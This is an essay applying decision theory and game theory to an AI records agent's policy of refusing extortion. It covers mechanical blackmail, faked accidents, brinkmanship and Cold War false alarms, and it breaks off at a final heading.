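The best-known analysis of refusal under error is in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict what it will do writes a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

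*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this into a problem called mechanical blackmail, with the same demand and harm as the running example. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target's response perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts payment.

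Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Both recommend paying once the letter has arrived, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she targets agents that follow either theory.

An agent using functional decision theory compares what would happen if its decision procedure gave different answers. The blackmailer predicts the procedure's answer to a blackmail letter and sends one only if that answer is "pay", in which case the agent loses $1,000. The agent therefore refuses, and would refuse even with a letter in its hand. It learns from the letter which situation it is deciding about, but it doesn't treat the letter's arrival as settled, because that depends on how the procedure responds to letters.

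Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. In 0.09% of cases, she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. An agent that pays still always receives a letter and loses $1,000. An agent that refuses receives a letter only when she makes this mistake, so its expected loss is $900 and it should still refuse. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, where both policies cost $1,000 on average.

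The paper then gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent would pay. This must be a mistake, because refusing at that rate costs only $110 on average, and the paper's payoffs justify paying only above 0.1%. The intended figure was probably 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100. A designer who copied the printed figure would have the agent give in to blackmailers with about a ninth of the error rate needed to justify paying.

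### The break-even accident rate

In mechanical blackmail, an agent that would pay is certain to receive a threat. A real firm that would pay might go for years without being threatened, which weakens the case for refusing.

Suppose that an accidental threat arrives in a given year with probability *a*. If none does, an agent known to pay receives a deliberate threat with probability *D*, while an agent known to refuse receives no deliberate threats at all. Let *H* be the harm and *C* the compliance cost. The refusing agent loses *aH* on average. The paying agent loses *C* whenever either kind of threat arrives, which happens with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*D*. Refusing is therefore better when

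*aH* < (*a* + (1 − *a*)*D*)*C*.

Rearranging gives the highest accident rate at which refusing is still worthwhile:

*a* < *DC* / (*H* − (1 − *D*)*C*).

With *H* at $1,000,000 and *C* at $1,000, the break-even rates are as follows.

| Chance that paying attracts a deliberate threat (*D*) | Break-even accident rate | Roughly one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 50% | 0.05% | 2,000 years |
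| 20% | 0.02% | 5,000 years |
| 1% | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| 0% | 0% | Never |

The top row reproduces the break-even rate for mechanical blackmail, and the bottom row reproduces Selten's result. If the agent's choice has no effect on deliberate threats, any chance of an accident is a reason to pay.

These rates are very low because the records are worth a thousand times the demand. If paying brings a 20% chance of extortion each year, a firm should keep to flat refusal only if it expects a harmful accident less than once in 5,000 years. If the records were worth $10,000, the break-even rate at *D* = 20% would rise to about 2.2%. For the stock-market virus, where the demand is two thirds of the harm, refusing would be right even if the researcher wrongly released the virus against a refuser 60% of the time.

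A firm that pays may also face more or larger demands than the formula assumes. If paying attracted 50 demands of $1,000 a year, refusing would be better up to an accident rate of about 5%. If extortionists raised their demands to $100,000 on learning that the firm pays, while demands caused by billing faults stayed at $1,000, the break-even accident rate at *D* = 20% would be about 2%. An operator should therefore use an estimate of what a reputation for paying would cost over time, rather than the amount in the current message.

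The accident rate should include only accidents in which paying would save the records. The formula also assumes that accidents are equally common under both policies, which is wrong for a contractor that tests its software only when customers refuse to pay.

### Wrong predictions and broken machines

An agent that refuses to pay can suffer the same average loss from a blackmailer who wrongly predicts that it will pay as from a billing system that sends a false notice. An exemption for accidents could remove the loss from the false notice, but no exemption could remove the loss from the blackmailer's wrong prediction.

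Suppose the agent adopts the rule "refuse, unless the blackmailer has wrongly predicted that I will pay". When a letter arrives, the agent reasons that the blackmailer must have expected it to pay, and that she was wrong because it refuses. The exception then applies, so the agent pays, which makes her prediction right. The same reasoning applies to every letter, so the agent in effect always pays, and a blackmailer who understands the rule can send a letter whenever she likes. For this reason, the agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe refuses even when it knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

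The billing software makes no prediction, so paying when it fails doesn't make it fail more often. If the agent could recognise every fault behind the 0.09% error rate, paying only for those faults would cost 90 cents a year on average instead of $900.

A mixture of the two is harder to classify. Suppose the blackmailer correctly predicts a refusal and decides not to run her program, but a bug starts it anyway. Paying wouldn't make a wrong prediction right, because she predicted correctly, but it would reward her for writing the program and give other blackmailers a reason to imitate the bug. An agent that wants to exempt faults from its policy of refusing therefore needs to know who built the machine and why, as well as whether it failed.

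### Is it irrational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin them if it became public, and who can keep it secret with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely reliably, but not infallibly. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table."

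The example is less damaging than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the break-even error rate for a $1 demand is one in a million. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's method, the victim should pay any blackmailer who makes mistakes more often than that, which would include nearly any human blackmailer. But the objection still applies when the demand is $1,000 and the error rate is 0.09%, just below the break-even rate of 0.1%. An agent that receives a letter in that case gives up $1,000,000 to save $1,000, even though it knows that refusing can no longer prevent the letter.

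The LessWrong user dxu replied that the victim shouldn't assume the letter is real. The blackmailer has to predict how the victim would respond, so the person reading the letter may exist only in that prediction, and a decision to refuse makes this very likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He saw what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it was relevant to what one should choose.

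They also disagree about how to measure success. Agents who pay do better than agents who refuse if we count only those who received a letter, but refusers often do better if we also count those the blackmailer left alone. Schwarz accepts this for purely selfish agents but denies that a population average is the right test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how well the theories do across many decision problems, however those problems came about.

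An operator doesn't need to settle this, because the case for a policy of refusal holds even if Schwarz is right about the individual act. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask what rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the best results over its lifetime, counting how the agent's dispositions affect the problems it meets. The operator of a records agent is in the engineer's position. Even causal decision theory recommends commitment if the chance comes early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents following it would pay to bind themselves to refuse.

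Schwarz's criticism does show that such a policy doesn't require functional decision theory. Evaluating an act by that theory means supposing that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't give, and he points out that nobody has a good account of how to assign probabilities under an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this is an open problem. The break-even formula avoids it by comparing how often threats reach agents that pay with how often they reach agents that refuse.

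Schwarz would instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about more than money. If the agent has enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to submission, refusing is its best choice even after a threat arrives, and blackmailers have reason not to target it. In the running example, defying an extortionist would have to be worth more than $999,000 to the agent. This design handles accidents well, because the agent has nobody to defy when the demand comes from a billing fault, so it pays. The agent would still have to work out whether a person was behind the message.

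Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does best only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, not on which theory it uses. Schwarz replies that an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that uses the theory for a world that punishes such agents. An operator has to make the same judgement about the extortionists its agent will meet. Some might attack a firm because it is known for refusing, in order to break that reputation, and the formula doesn't account for them.

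### Threateners who ignore the policy

The formula also assumes that every extortionist responds to the target's policy. But as DiGiovanni argues, threateners have as much reason as targets to ignore the other side's policy, since they may expect many targets to comply.

He models bargaining demands in general as a game of Chicken. If both sides avoid learning about each other's commitments, they are in effect moving at the same time. Each will be more tempted to hold firm the more it expects the other to give way, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match. For extortion, the result is the simultaneous game in the first table, where refusing is never better than paying and is sometimes far worse.

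Even a few such threateners can make refusal a bad policy. Suppose there are no accidents, and a share *q* of the extortionists who would threaten a paying firm would also threaten a refusing one and carry out the threat. Refusing is then better only if *q* is below *C*/*H*, which is 0.1% in the running example. With *D* at 20% and an accident rate of 0.01%, the limit drops to about 0.05%, or one extortionist in 2,000. Refusal remains better at much higher values of *q* when the demand is close to the harm. If the records were worth $1,500, a firm facing no accidents should refuse a $1,000 demand unless more than two thirds of extortionists ignored its policy.

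One commenter objected that an agent could read the other side's source code, see that it will reject an excessive demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that the agent making the excessive demand can instead commit to it first and leave the other side to adapt. But he doesn't expect aggressive commitments to be the norm, because they are generally riskier than fair ones.

The extortionist's payoffs partly support that expectation. An extortionist who threatens everyone earns the same from targets that pay as one who threatens only those targets, but loses $500 on every target that refuses. If finding out a target's policy is free, then by Selten's argument, this time applied to the threatener, any chance of meeting a refuser makes indiscriminate threats the worse strategy.

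Finding out whether a target will refuse usually costs money. At $50 per target, checking is worthwhile only when more than one target in ten refuses. Below that level, extortionists do better by threatening everyone and accepting an occasional loss. A firm that refuses while nearly everyone else pays will therefore receive as many threats as the others, and will lose its records when extortionists carry them out.

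## Estimating how often accidents will be faked

An extortionist could exploit an accident exemption by copying the contractor's billing notice and changing the account number. How many extortionists try this depends on how often the agent pays, which should in turn depend on how many notices are fake. A simple game-theoretic model gives the equilibrium between the two.

### A game with genuine and feigned accidents

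Player One picks A (no threat), B (a genuine accident) or C (a feigned accident). If he picks A, the game ends. If he picks B or C, Player Two learns only that he didn't pick A, and she must then choose X (refuse) or Y (make allowance), as the firm does when it pays a false notice to save its records.

| | Player Two refuses (X) | Player Two makes allowance (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| No threat (A) | One gets 3; Two gets 0 | One gets 3; Two gets 0 |
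| Genuine accident (B) | One gets 2; Two gets 0 | One gets 2; Two gets 2 |
| Feigned accident (C) | One gets 0; Two gets 1 | One gets 6; Two gets 0 |

Player One never wants a genuine accident, because it leaves him with 2 instead of 3. If he fakes one, he gets 6 if it works and 0 if it fails. Player Two would rather make allowance for a genuine accident and refuse a fake.

If nobody ever makes mistakes, Player Two has no good way to decide. She might reason that Player One would never choose B, so he must have chosen C and she should refuse. But Player One could foresee her refusal and would pick A, so she would never get to move. If she does get to move, some part of that reasoning is wrong, and she can't tell which.

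Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, makes this complaint about game theory in general, arguing that standard solutions let a player hold largely arbitrary beliefs about moves that should never have happened. He proposes a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which a player's response must be best under every belief consistent with the players' strategies. The three-move game has no such equilibrium, because refusing is best if the event was fake and making allowance is best if it was genuine.

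### Solving the game when mistakes happen

The difficulty disappears if accidents really do happen at some rate, because Player Two can then work out the odds. Suppose each of Player One's moves happens by mistake with probability at least *t*, where *t* is small. These are trembles like those in Selten's test. Let *b* and *c* be the probabilities of B and C, and let *x* be the probability that Player Two refuses. Player One's expected payoff is

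3(1 − *b* − *c*) + 2*b* + 6*c*(1 − *x*).

Raising *b* lowers this, so he keeps *b* at its minimum, *t*. His payoff is then

3 − *t* + 3*c*(1 − 2*x*).

Player Two gets 2 when she makes allowance for a genuine accident and 1 when she refuses a fake, so her expected payoff is

2*t*(1 − *x*) + *cx* = 2*t* + (*c* − 2*t*)*x*.

If she refuses less than half the time, 1 − 2*x* is positive and Player One does best to fake as often as he can. That puts *c* far above 2*t*, so she would do better to refuse every time. If she refuses more than half the time, he does best to fake as little as he can. Then *c* falls to *t*, which is below 2*t*, so she would do better to make allowance every time. In equilibrium, therefore, she refuses exactly half the time and he plays C with probability 2*t*.

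Apparent accidents then happen with probability 3*t*, and genuine ones with probability *t*. Only one apparent accident in three is genuine.

The result doesn't depend on the odd idea of feigning an accident by mistake, although such slips make up half of the probability of C. If only B can happen by mistake, Player One still plays C with probability 2*t*, but always on purpose.

### How many fakes an exemption can attract

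When Player Two sees an apparent accident in this equilibrium, making allowance gets her 2 one time in three, and refusing gets her 1 two times in three. Fakes have become common enough that she gains nothing by being lenient instead of refusing, since both average two thirds.

The ratio of fakes to genuine accidents depends only on the target's stakes. It equals what the target gains by making allowance for a genuine accident, divided by what it loses by making allowance for a fake. In the game this ratio is 2 to 1, but for the firm it can be much higher. If the extortionist copies the billing notice but has no access to the records, his fake is as harmless as the contractor's stray template, and the same limit applies. There could be 999 fakes for every genuine notice. Paying them all would then cost $1,000,000 per genuine fault, the same as refusing them all.

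How often the target is lenient depends instead on what the faker stands to gain or lose. If a copied notice costs $10 to send, fakers break even when the agent pays 1% of notices. An agent that paid at this equilibrium rate would lose the records in 99 of 100 genuine faults, even though its exemption was meant to save them.

For the same reason, punishing fakers would let Player Two refuse less often but would not reduce the number of fakes. Suppose a refused fake lowered Player One's payoff by a further 3, to −3. Player Two would then need to refuse only one time in three, which is good for the victims of genuine accidents, but fakes would still outnumber accidents two to one. Making accidents rarer would reduce the number of fakes, because *c* is always twice *t*. A contractor that halves its billing faults also halves the number of fakes that can pass for them.

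### When the ratio doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the target can't tell fakes from genuine accidents and would rather refuse a fake. The second assumption is false if the extortionist has automated a real erasure, because refusing then costs the firm $1,000,000. An agent that decides case by case would therefore pay even a threat it knew to be fake, and its behaviour wouldn't limit the number of fakes. An agent committed to refusing deliberate threats would refuse any fake it recognised. If it can't recognise any, its exemption for accidents amounts to a policy of paying everyone, and the operator should use the break-even accident rate for a firm that pays.

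Fakes also multiply only if enough people know that the agent is lenient and are willing to send them. The figure of 999 fakes per genuine notice is therefore an upper limit rather than a forecast. If extortionists sent only 50 per genuine notice, always paying would cost the firm $51,000 per genuine fault, and the exemption would still be well worth having. The exemption may work best when it is new, before anyone has learned to exploit it.

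Finally, neither player in the game can commit in advance. If Player Two could credibly announce that she would make allowance slightly less than half the time, Player One would no longer gain by faking accidents. Player Two would still make allowance for nearly half of genuine accidents. But like paying 30% of demands, this policy leaves little room for error.

The payoffs also unrealistically make Player Two better off when she refuses a fake, which gives her 1, than when nobody threatens her, which gives her 0. Subtracting 1 from both of her payoffs for a feigned accident corrects this without changing the equilibrium, since her choice depends only on the difference between them. Her average payoff over the whole game is then zero, the same as if she refused everything.

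### Evidence that people hide behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tested whether people act more selfishly when others might blame chance for the outcome. They paired up students and let one of each pair, the dictator, divide $20 between them. In some rounds, a division might be imposed at random instead. In one version, half of these imposed divisions gave the partner $1 and half gave $19. Everyone saw the final division, but the partner couldn't tell whether the dictator had chosen it or it had been made at random.

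When chance never determined the split, 69% of dictators divided the money equally and 3% (one person) gave $1. When chance determined the split 75% of the time, only 34% of the dictators who got to choose divided the money equally, and 48% gave $1. In a second version, where the imposed splits gave the partner either nothing or everything, no dictator gave $1. The dictators were evidently choosing amounts that chance might have imposed.

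This fits the game's prediction that more accidents bring more fakes, but the increase levelled off. Dictators became significantly more likely to give the same amount as chance when the probability of intervention rose from 0 to 25% and from 25% to 50%, but not from 50% to 75%. At 75%, the highest level, chance imposed the $1 division 37.5% of the time and dictators chose it in about 12% of cases overall, so roughly a quarter of the $1 divisions were deliberate fakes.

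The experiment doesn't test the two-to-one ratio, because the partners couldn't refuse and the dictators had only their reputations to protect. But many of the dictators still used the cover, even though they were students playing for $20 with no experience of extortion.

### Reading an unexpected move as a mistake or a message

Game theorists have two main ways to interpret an unexpected move. Selten treated it as a slip, which reveals nothing about what the player will do next. Under forward induction, an idea associated with Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, the observer looks for a purpose that would make the move rational. In the lecture slides *Equilibrium Refinements*, Wolitzky (2024) says that the first interpretation makes sense if unexpected moves are mistakes, and the second if they are deliberate attempts to influence other players.

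An observer can read an unexpected move as a mistake or as deliberate, and each reading requires her to give up a different belief. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes this as a choice about which beliefs take priority. If she assumes a mistake, she can keep her beliefs about the other players' aims and treat the move as uninformative. If she looks for a purpose, she revises those beliefs until the move makes sense. Similarly, an agent that receives a strange billing notice can keep its belief that the contractor is honest and conclude that the software has failed, or it can conclude that somebody wants money.

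In the three-move game, Player Two can interpret Player One's move in two ways, and each fails if she always relies on it. If she uses forward induction, she assumes that he chose C on purpose, because B is always worse for him than A, and she refuses. He then has no reason to fake an accident, so if he makes no mistakes other than genuine accidents, every apparent accident she refuses is genuine. If she instead assumes that he slipped, and that slips into B and C are equally likely, making allowance gets her 1 on average and refusing gets her one half. She therefore makes allowance, which lets him profit by pretending to slip.

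Forward induction can also lead players to see a signal where there is none. Wolitzky gives the example of two players who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Before they choose, one of them can publicly burn some of his own money. Burning it would make sense only if he then meant to hold out for his favourite outcome, so the other player should give way. But if burning money would work that well, he would refrain only if he expected to get his favourite outcome anyway, so the other player should give way in that case too. He gets what he wants just because he could have burned money. Wolitzky calls the argument slick and notes that it depends on the order in which the players rule out bad strategies.

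Milchtaich suggests the milder rule of preferring explanations in which nobody did something strictly worse for themselves than an available alternative. This is sensible when explaining choices, but it is misleading when the cause may be a fault. Sending false notices is bad for the contractor, so an agent that applied the rule to every notice would never believe that a billing fault had caused one.

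A related rule, the intuitive criterion, is more useful here. It rules out any sender who would have been worse off sending the message, however the recipient responded. If staging a convincing fault costs $5,000, nobody would do it to collect $1,000 from one firm, but somebody might do it to collect $1,000 from each of ten firms.

An agent can therefore reasonably treat a notice as a mistake when such faults are known to happen and nobody who could have staged this one would gain from the agent's leniency. If somebody would gain and could easily have staged it, the agent should look for a purpose. The right interpretation can change over time, even if the notices look the same. A strange notice is probably a fault if it arrives before an operator publishes an exemption for accidents, but the same notice deserves more suspicion a year afterwards.

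### Threats that leave something to chance

Both readings assume an event is either a mistake or a deliberate act. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a tactic that combines the two in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. The book was first published in 1960, and most of its examples come from the Cold War.

Threateners normally have to say that they *will* act, because saying that they *may* act admits that they are still free not to. Schelling's exception is a threat whose final outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. Suppose a man in a rowing boat wants the other passenger to row. She won't believe him if he says he will otherwise tip the boat over and drown them both. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, she has a reason to row, even though he doesn't want to drown either. He has to put the boat in real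 danger, because just saying that it might tip over wouldn't persuade her.

The purest version is an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner tells the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day until they meet his demands, that each spin has a known probability of starting a total war, and that he can't stop it. He never has to decide to start a war. The daily risk must be small, because a large one might destroy everyone before the Russians had time to comply.

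Schelling calls the deliberate creation of such a risk brinkmanship. He compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite trying not to, rather than a cliff edge where he can choose whether to jump. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2024) quotes a later book in which Schelling wrote, "The risk is intended, but not the disaster."

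The same tactic could work on a firm. Suppose the manager of a storage company wants an extra $1,000 from a firm whose records it keeps. Losing the records would cost him $50,000 in compensation, so a threat to erase them wouldn't be credible. Instead, he replaces his tested maintenance program with an untested one that has a 1% chance each night of destroying the records, and promises to switch back when the firm pays. On average, this costs him $500 a night and the firm $10,000 a night. Over 30 nights, the chance of losing the records is about 26%.

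If the records disappear on the twelfth night, the deletion really is an accident. The manager didn't choose that night and would have preferred the records to survive. The logs will show a software bug, and his staff can truthfully say they tried to prevent the deletion. An honest inquiry will therefore find no intent to erase the records.

This makes brinkmanship harder to detect than a feigned accident, which involves a false story that could be disproved. The manager is still making a deliberate threat, because he set up the nightly risk to make the firm pay. If the agent looks only at the deletion, it will treat him like a contractor with faulty software.

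Holding out for a while without a loss doesn't show that the risk was exaggerated. Schelling compares this to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no reason to think the game is safe. If the firm refuses for 30 nights and keeps its records, the chance of losing them on the next night is still 1%.

### How giving way affects later demands

Paying the storage manager at once would cost the agent $1,000, much less than the $10,000 it expects to lose on the first night. But the manager, unlike faulty software, would learn something from the payment.

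Hwang models this with two parties who bargain repeatedly. In each period a proposer makes an offer, and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing for that period, as in a strike. The proposer doesn't know how bad an offer the vetoer would accept. In the equilibria with brinkmanship, he risks a rejection by making an offer that only a weak vetoer would accept. If she accepts, he learns that she is weak and from then on offers only the minimum she will take, which leaves her no better off than with no deal.

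She therefore has good reason to reject the first offer, even if it is better than nothing, unless it is generous enough to make up for all the worse offers that will follow. Hwang concludes that brinkmanship is unlikely to succeed, and in his model only risk-seeking proposers try it.

His result supports refusing the storage manager, but two differences between the cases weaken that support. A vetoer who rejects a bad offer loses one period's gains and can bargain again, whereas a firm that loses its records can't get them back. The danger in the model also comes from the proposer's uncertainty about the vetoer, not from a random process like Schelling's roulette wheel. The prospect of later demands is still a reason not to pay. If the manager would then ask for $1,000 every month, a firm that paid once would have to pay $12,000 a year or face the same risk later.

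Hwang also finds that a vetoer can sometimes do better by setting a precondition and refusing to consider any offer that falls short of it. For example, the firm might refuse to discuss fees until the manager restores the tested program. In the model, this works only if the proposer is likely to meet the precondition.

### Who set the level of risk

The deletion doesn't show intent, so the agent has to look at how the risk changed beforehand. Suppose the storage company normally has a 0.1% chance of losing a customer's records in a given month. During a dispute over fees, its manager stops routine maintenance and the chance rises to 5%. If the records disappear that month, there is a 98% chance that the added risk caused the loss. The cause may be an ordinary disk failure, but most such failures wouldn't have happened if the manager had kept up maintenance.

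A rise in risk doesn't prove coercion. Schelling points out that armed forces on alert in a crisis are more likely to start a war by accident, even if their governments ordered the alert purely as a precaution. The danger may put pressure on the other side even if nobody intended it to. A storage company that rushes out a security patch may likewise put its customers' records at risk for a good reason. People may also raise the risk without planning to. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that human emotions can bring chance into bargaining in ways that rational accounts don't predict.

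When the risk arose and what would end it help to distinguish these cases. A patch raises the risk for every customer, and the danger passes once the software is stable, whether or not anyone pays. The manager raised the risk for one customer during a dispute, could easily lower it, and will do so only if paid. If he knew that the firm would never pay to end such a risk, he would have little reason to create it. The risk therefore depends on the firm's policy, even though the deletion itself is not a response to anything.

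If the accident exemption depended only on who caused the event, it would cover the manager. The agent also has to ask who set the level of risk, and whether that person would have set it lower for a customer known to refuse. In the boulder example, suppose someone loosens the rocks on a hillside and charges drivers for safe passage. He hasn't aimed a boulder at anybody, but drivers who pay him give him a reason to loosen more rocks.

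## How states have told accidents from attacks

Governments have had to judge, often within minutes, whether apparent attacks were accidents. A state known to retaliate against every attack gives others little reason to attack it, but it might also start a war over a faulty sensor or a stray missile. This is another form of the refuse-all problem. The apparent attacker usually hadn't demanded anything, so these cases weren't extortion, but officials still had to work out whether anyone meant harm.

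### Intended acts with unintended effects

In strategic studies, escalation means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. Morgan and colleagues (2008), in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three ways it can happen:

- In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses such a line because it expects to gain.
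- In inadvertent escalation, a state means to act but doesn't realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a line.
- In accidental escalation, nobody in charge intended the event at all. A crew bombs the wrong target, a machine fails, or troops do something their leaders didn't want.

China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 was a case of inadvertent escalation. United Nations forces advanced into North Korea on purpose, but Washington had dismissed the possibility that this would bring China into the war. China had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly. The bombing of London on 24 August 1940 was accidental, as a small group of German bombers hit the city by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

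The political scientist Barry Posen made inadvertent escalation a distinct subject of study. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (1982), he warned that a conventional war in Europe could push leaders into decisions they didn't want to make. NATO might bomb Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines just to win the conventional war. Moscow, losing its warning system and part of its nuclear force, might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) treats this danger as one that naturally accompanies conventional war and can arise without an accident or a desire for nuclear war.

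The example shows why asking whether an act was intentional isn't enough. Soviet investigators at a bombed radar station would have found plenty of evidence that NATO meant to bomb it, but that evidence wouldn't have shown that NATO was preparing a nuclear strike. An accidental threat can therefore consist entirely of intentional acts, as long as none was meant to influence the target. Deliberate escalation isn't always a threat. *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes escalation meant to improve a state's position in the fighting from escalation meant to signal that worse will follow. Only the second kind, which includes Schelling's brinkmanship, is a deliberate threat.

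A state can't deter inadvertent escalation, because the other side doesn't know it is making a choice. The state has to explain where the line is, which can also be dangerous. Soviet leaders, for example, could hardly have told NATO that a conventional war would leave Soviet nuclear forces open to attack. The remedies for accidents and deliberate attacks can also conflict. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, measures to deter deliberate attacks may make accidents more likely, while measures to build confidence may suggest that a state is reluctant to fight. A designer who adds an exemption for accidents to an AI agent's policy of refusal faces the same conflict.

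### A lost spy plane, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew an American U-2 spy plane towards the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. According to the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008), who reconstructed the flight from the pilot's journals and government records, the northern lights kept Maultsby from navigating by the stars, and his compass was useless so close to the pole. He strayed more than a thousand miles off course and into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, in the far north-east of Siberia. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down but couldn't climb high enough.

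The Soviets saw a lone American military plane that might have been scouting for an attack or carrying a nuclear bomb. It stayed over their territory for about an hour and a quarter, according to the National Security Archive (2008). The best evidence of an accident was that Maultsby asked for directions in uncoded radio messages and later sent a Mayday call. At one point an unfamiliar voice used his call sign and gave him a heading that would have taken him deeper into the Soviet Union. Dobbs presumes that the Russians were trying to lure him in, which would mean that somebody on the Soviet side knew he was lost.

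American commanders could follow the plane because they were intercepting Soviet air-defence signals, but they wouldn't tell Maultsby exactly where he was for fear of revealing the interception. They sent two fighters armed with nuclear missiles to meet him, and took more than an hour and a half to inform the defence secretary. That afternoon, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the president's advisers that the plane had strayed because of a navigational error, according to the National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). President Kennedy decided to say nothing about the flight unless the Soviets publicised it (Bundy, 1962, *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*).

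The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* whether the flight was a provocation, and pointed out that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied within hours. The *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* said that the plane had no weapons or cameras and was sampling the air for traces of Soviet tests, and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error and called for help on open radio. Soviet listeners could have confirmed the call, but Moscow could not check the plane for weapons or cameras because it had already returned to Alaska.

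Khrushchev had good reason to be suspicious in 1962, because the Americans had feigned an accident with the same type of plane two years earlier and could have faked a distress call just as easily. After a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on a spying mission in May 1960, NASA said that a weather research plane might have strayed after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. NASA now acknowledges in *U-2* that this was a cover story. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had the pilot alive and most of the plane, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the U.S. National Archives.

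Khrushchev's letter also discusses a U-2 that had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin that summer. The Americans blamed bad weather, and Khrushchev says he believed them because the weather there had indeed been poor, which the Soviets could check for themselves. But he added that no storm could have blown an American plane into Soviet airspace if its commanders hadn't ordered it to fly nearby. He could accept that the crossing was an accident and still hold the Americans responsible for the risk, much as a firm might with the storage manager who stopped routine maintenance.

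### Five missiles on a screen, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. They needed an answer within minutes, because a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. Relations between the two countries were unusually bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*), and the Americans were about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

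Petrov reported the alarm as false. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were far too few. He also said that Soviet ground radar showed no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. The empty radar screens were therefore weak evidence at first and stronger evidence as time passed. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to a single satellite.

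Suppose, using invented figures, that one attack in 50 would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that half of all false alarms would show five or fewer. Seeing only five would then raise the odds of a false alarm 25-fold. The real figures depended on American war plans that Petrov didn't know, and he described his decision as partly an educated guess.

None of Petrov's evidence came from the Americans, who had launched nothing and didn't know about the alarm. If they had known that the Soviets would dismiss five missiles, they could have begun a real attack with five, but that wouldn't have destroyed enough of the Soviet arsenal to prevent retaliation. By contrast, an extortionist can disguise a threat as a billing notice and collect $1,000 as easily as with an open threat. The radar evidence was even harder to fake, since an attacker would have had to hide real missiles from the radar.

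### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators reported that it might be a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Officers activated the briefcase that lets the Russian president communicate with his commanders about a nuclear strike, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time.

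A single missile was less reassuring in this case than five had been in 1983, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with one nuclear explosion high above the country, which would blind their radars before the main force arrived. A small number of missiles is therefore evidence of an accident only if a small attack would achieve nothing.

Within minutes, radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, which settled whether it was a threat. It came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Its path was very strong evidence because a missile flying away from its supposed target can do little damage there, whatever the people who launched it intended.

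Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew. The notice would have helped them interpret what they saw, but it couldn't have proved the rocket harmless, because an attacker could announce a research flight and launch a weapon instead. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating. Some say the president had minutes to decide, while others think the warning system worked as intended and later accounts exaggerated the danger.

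### A missile lands in Pakistan, March 2022

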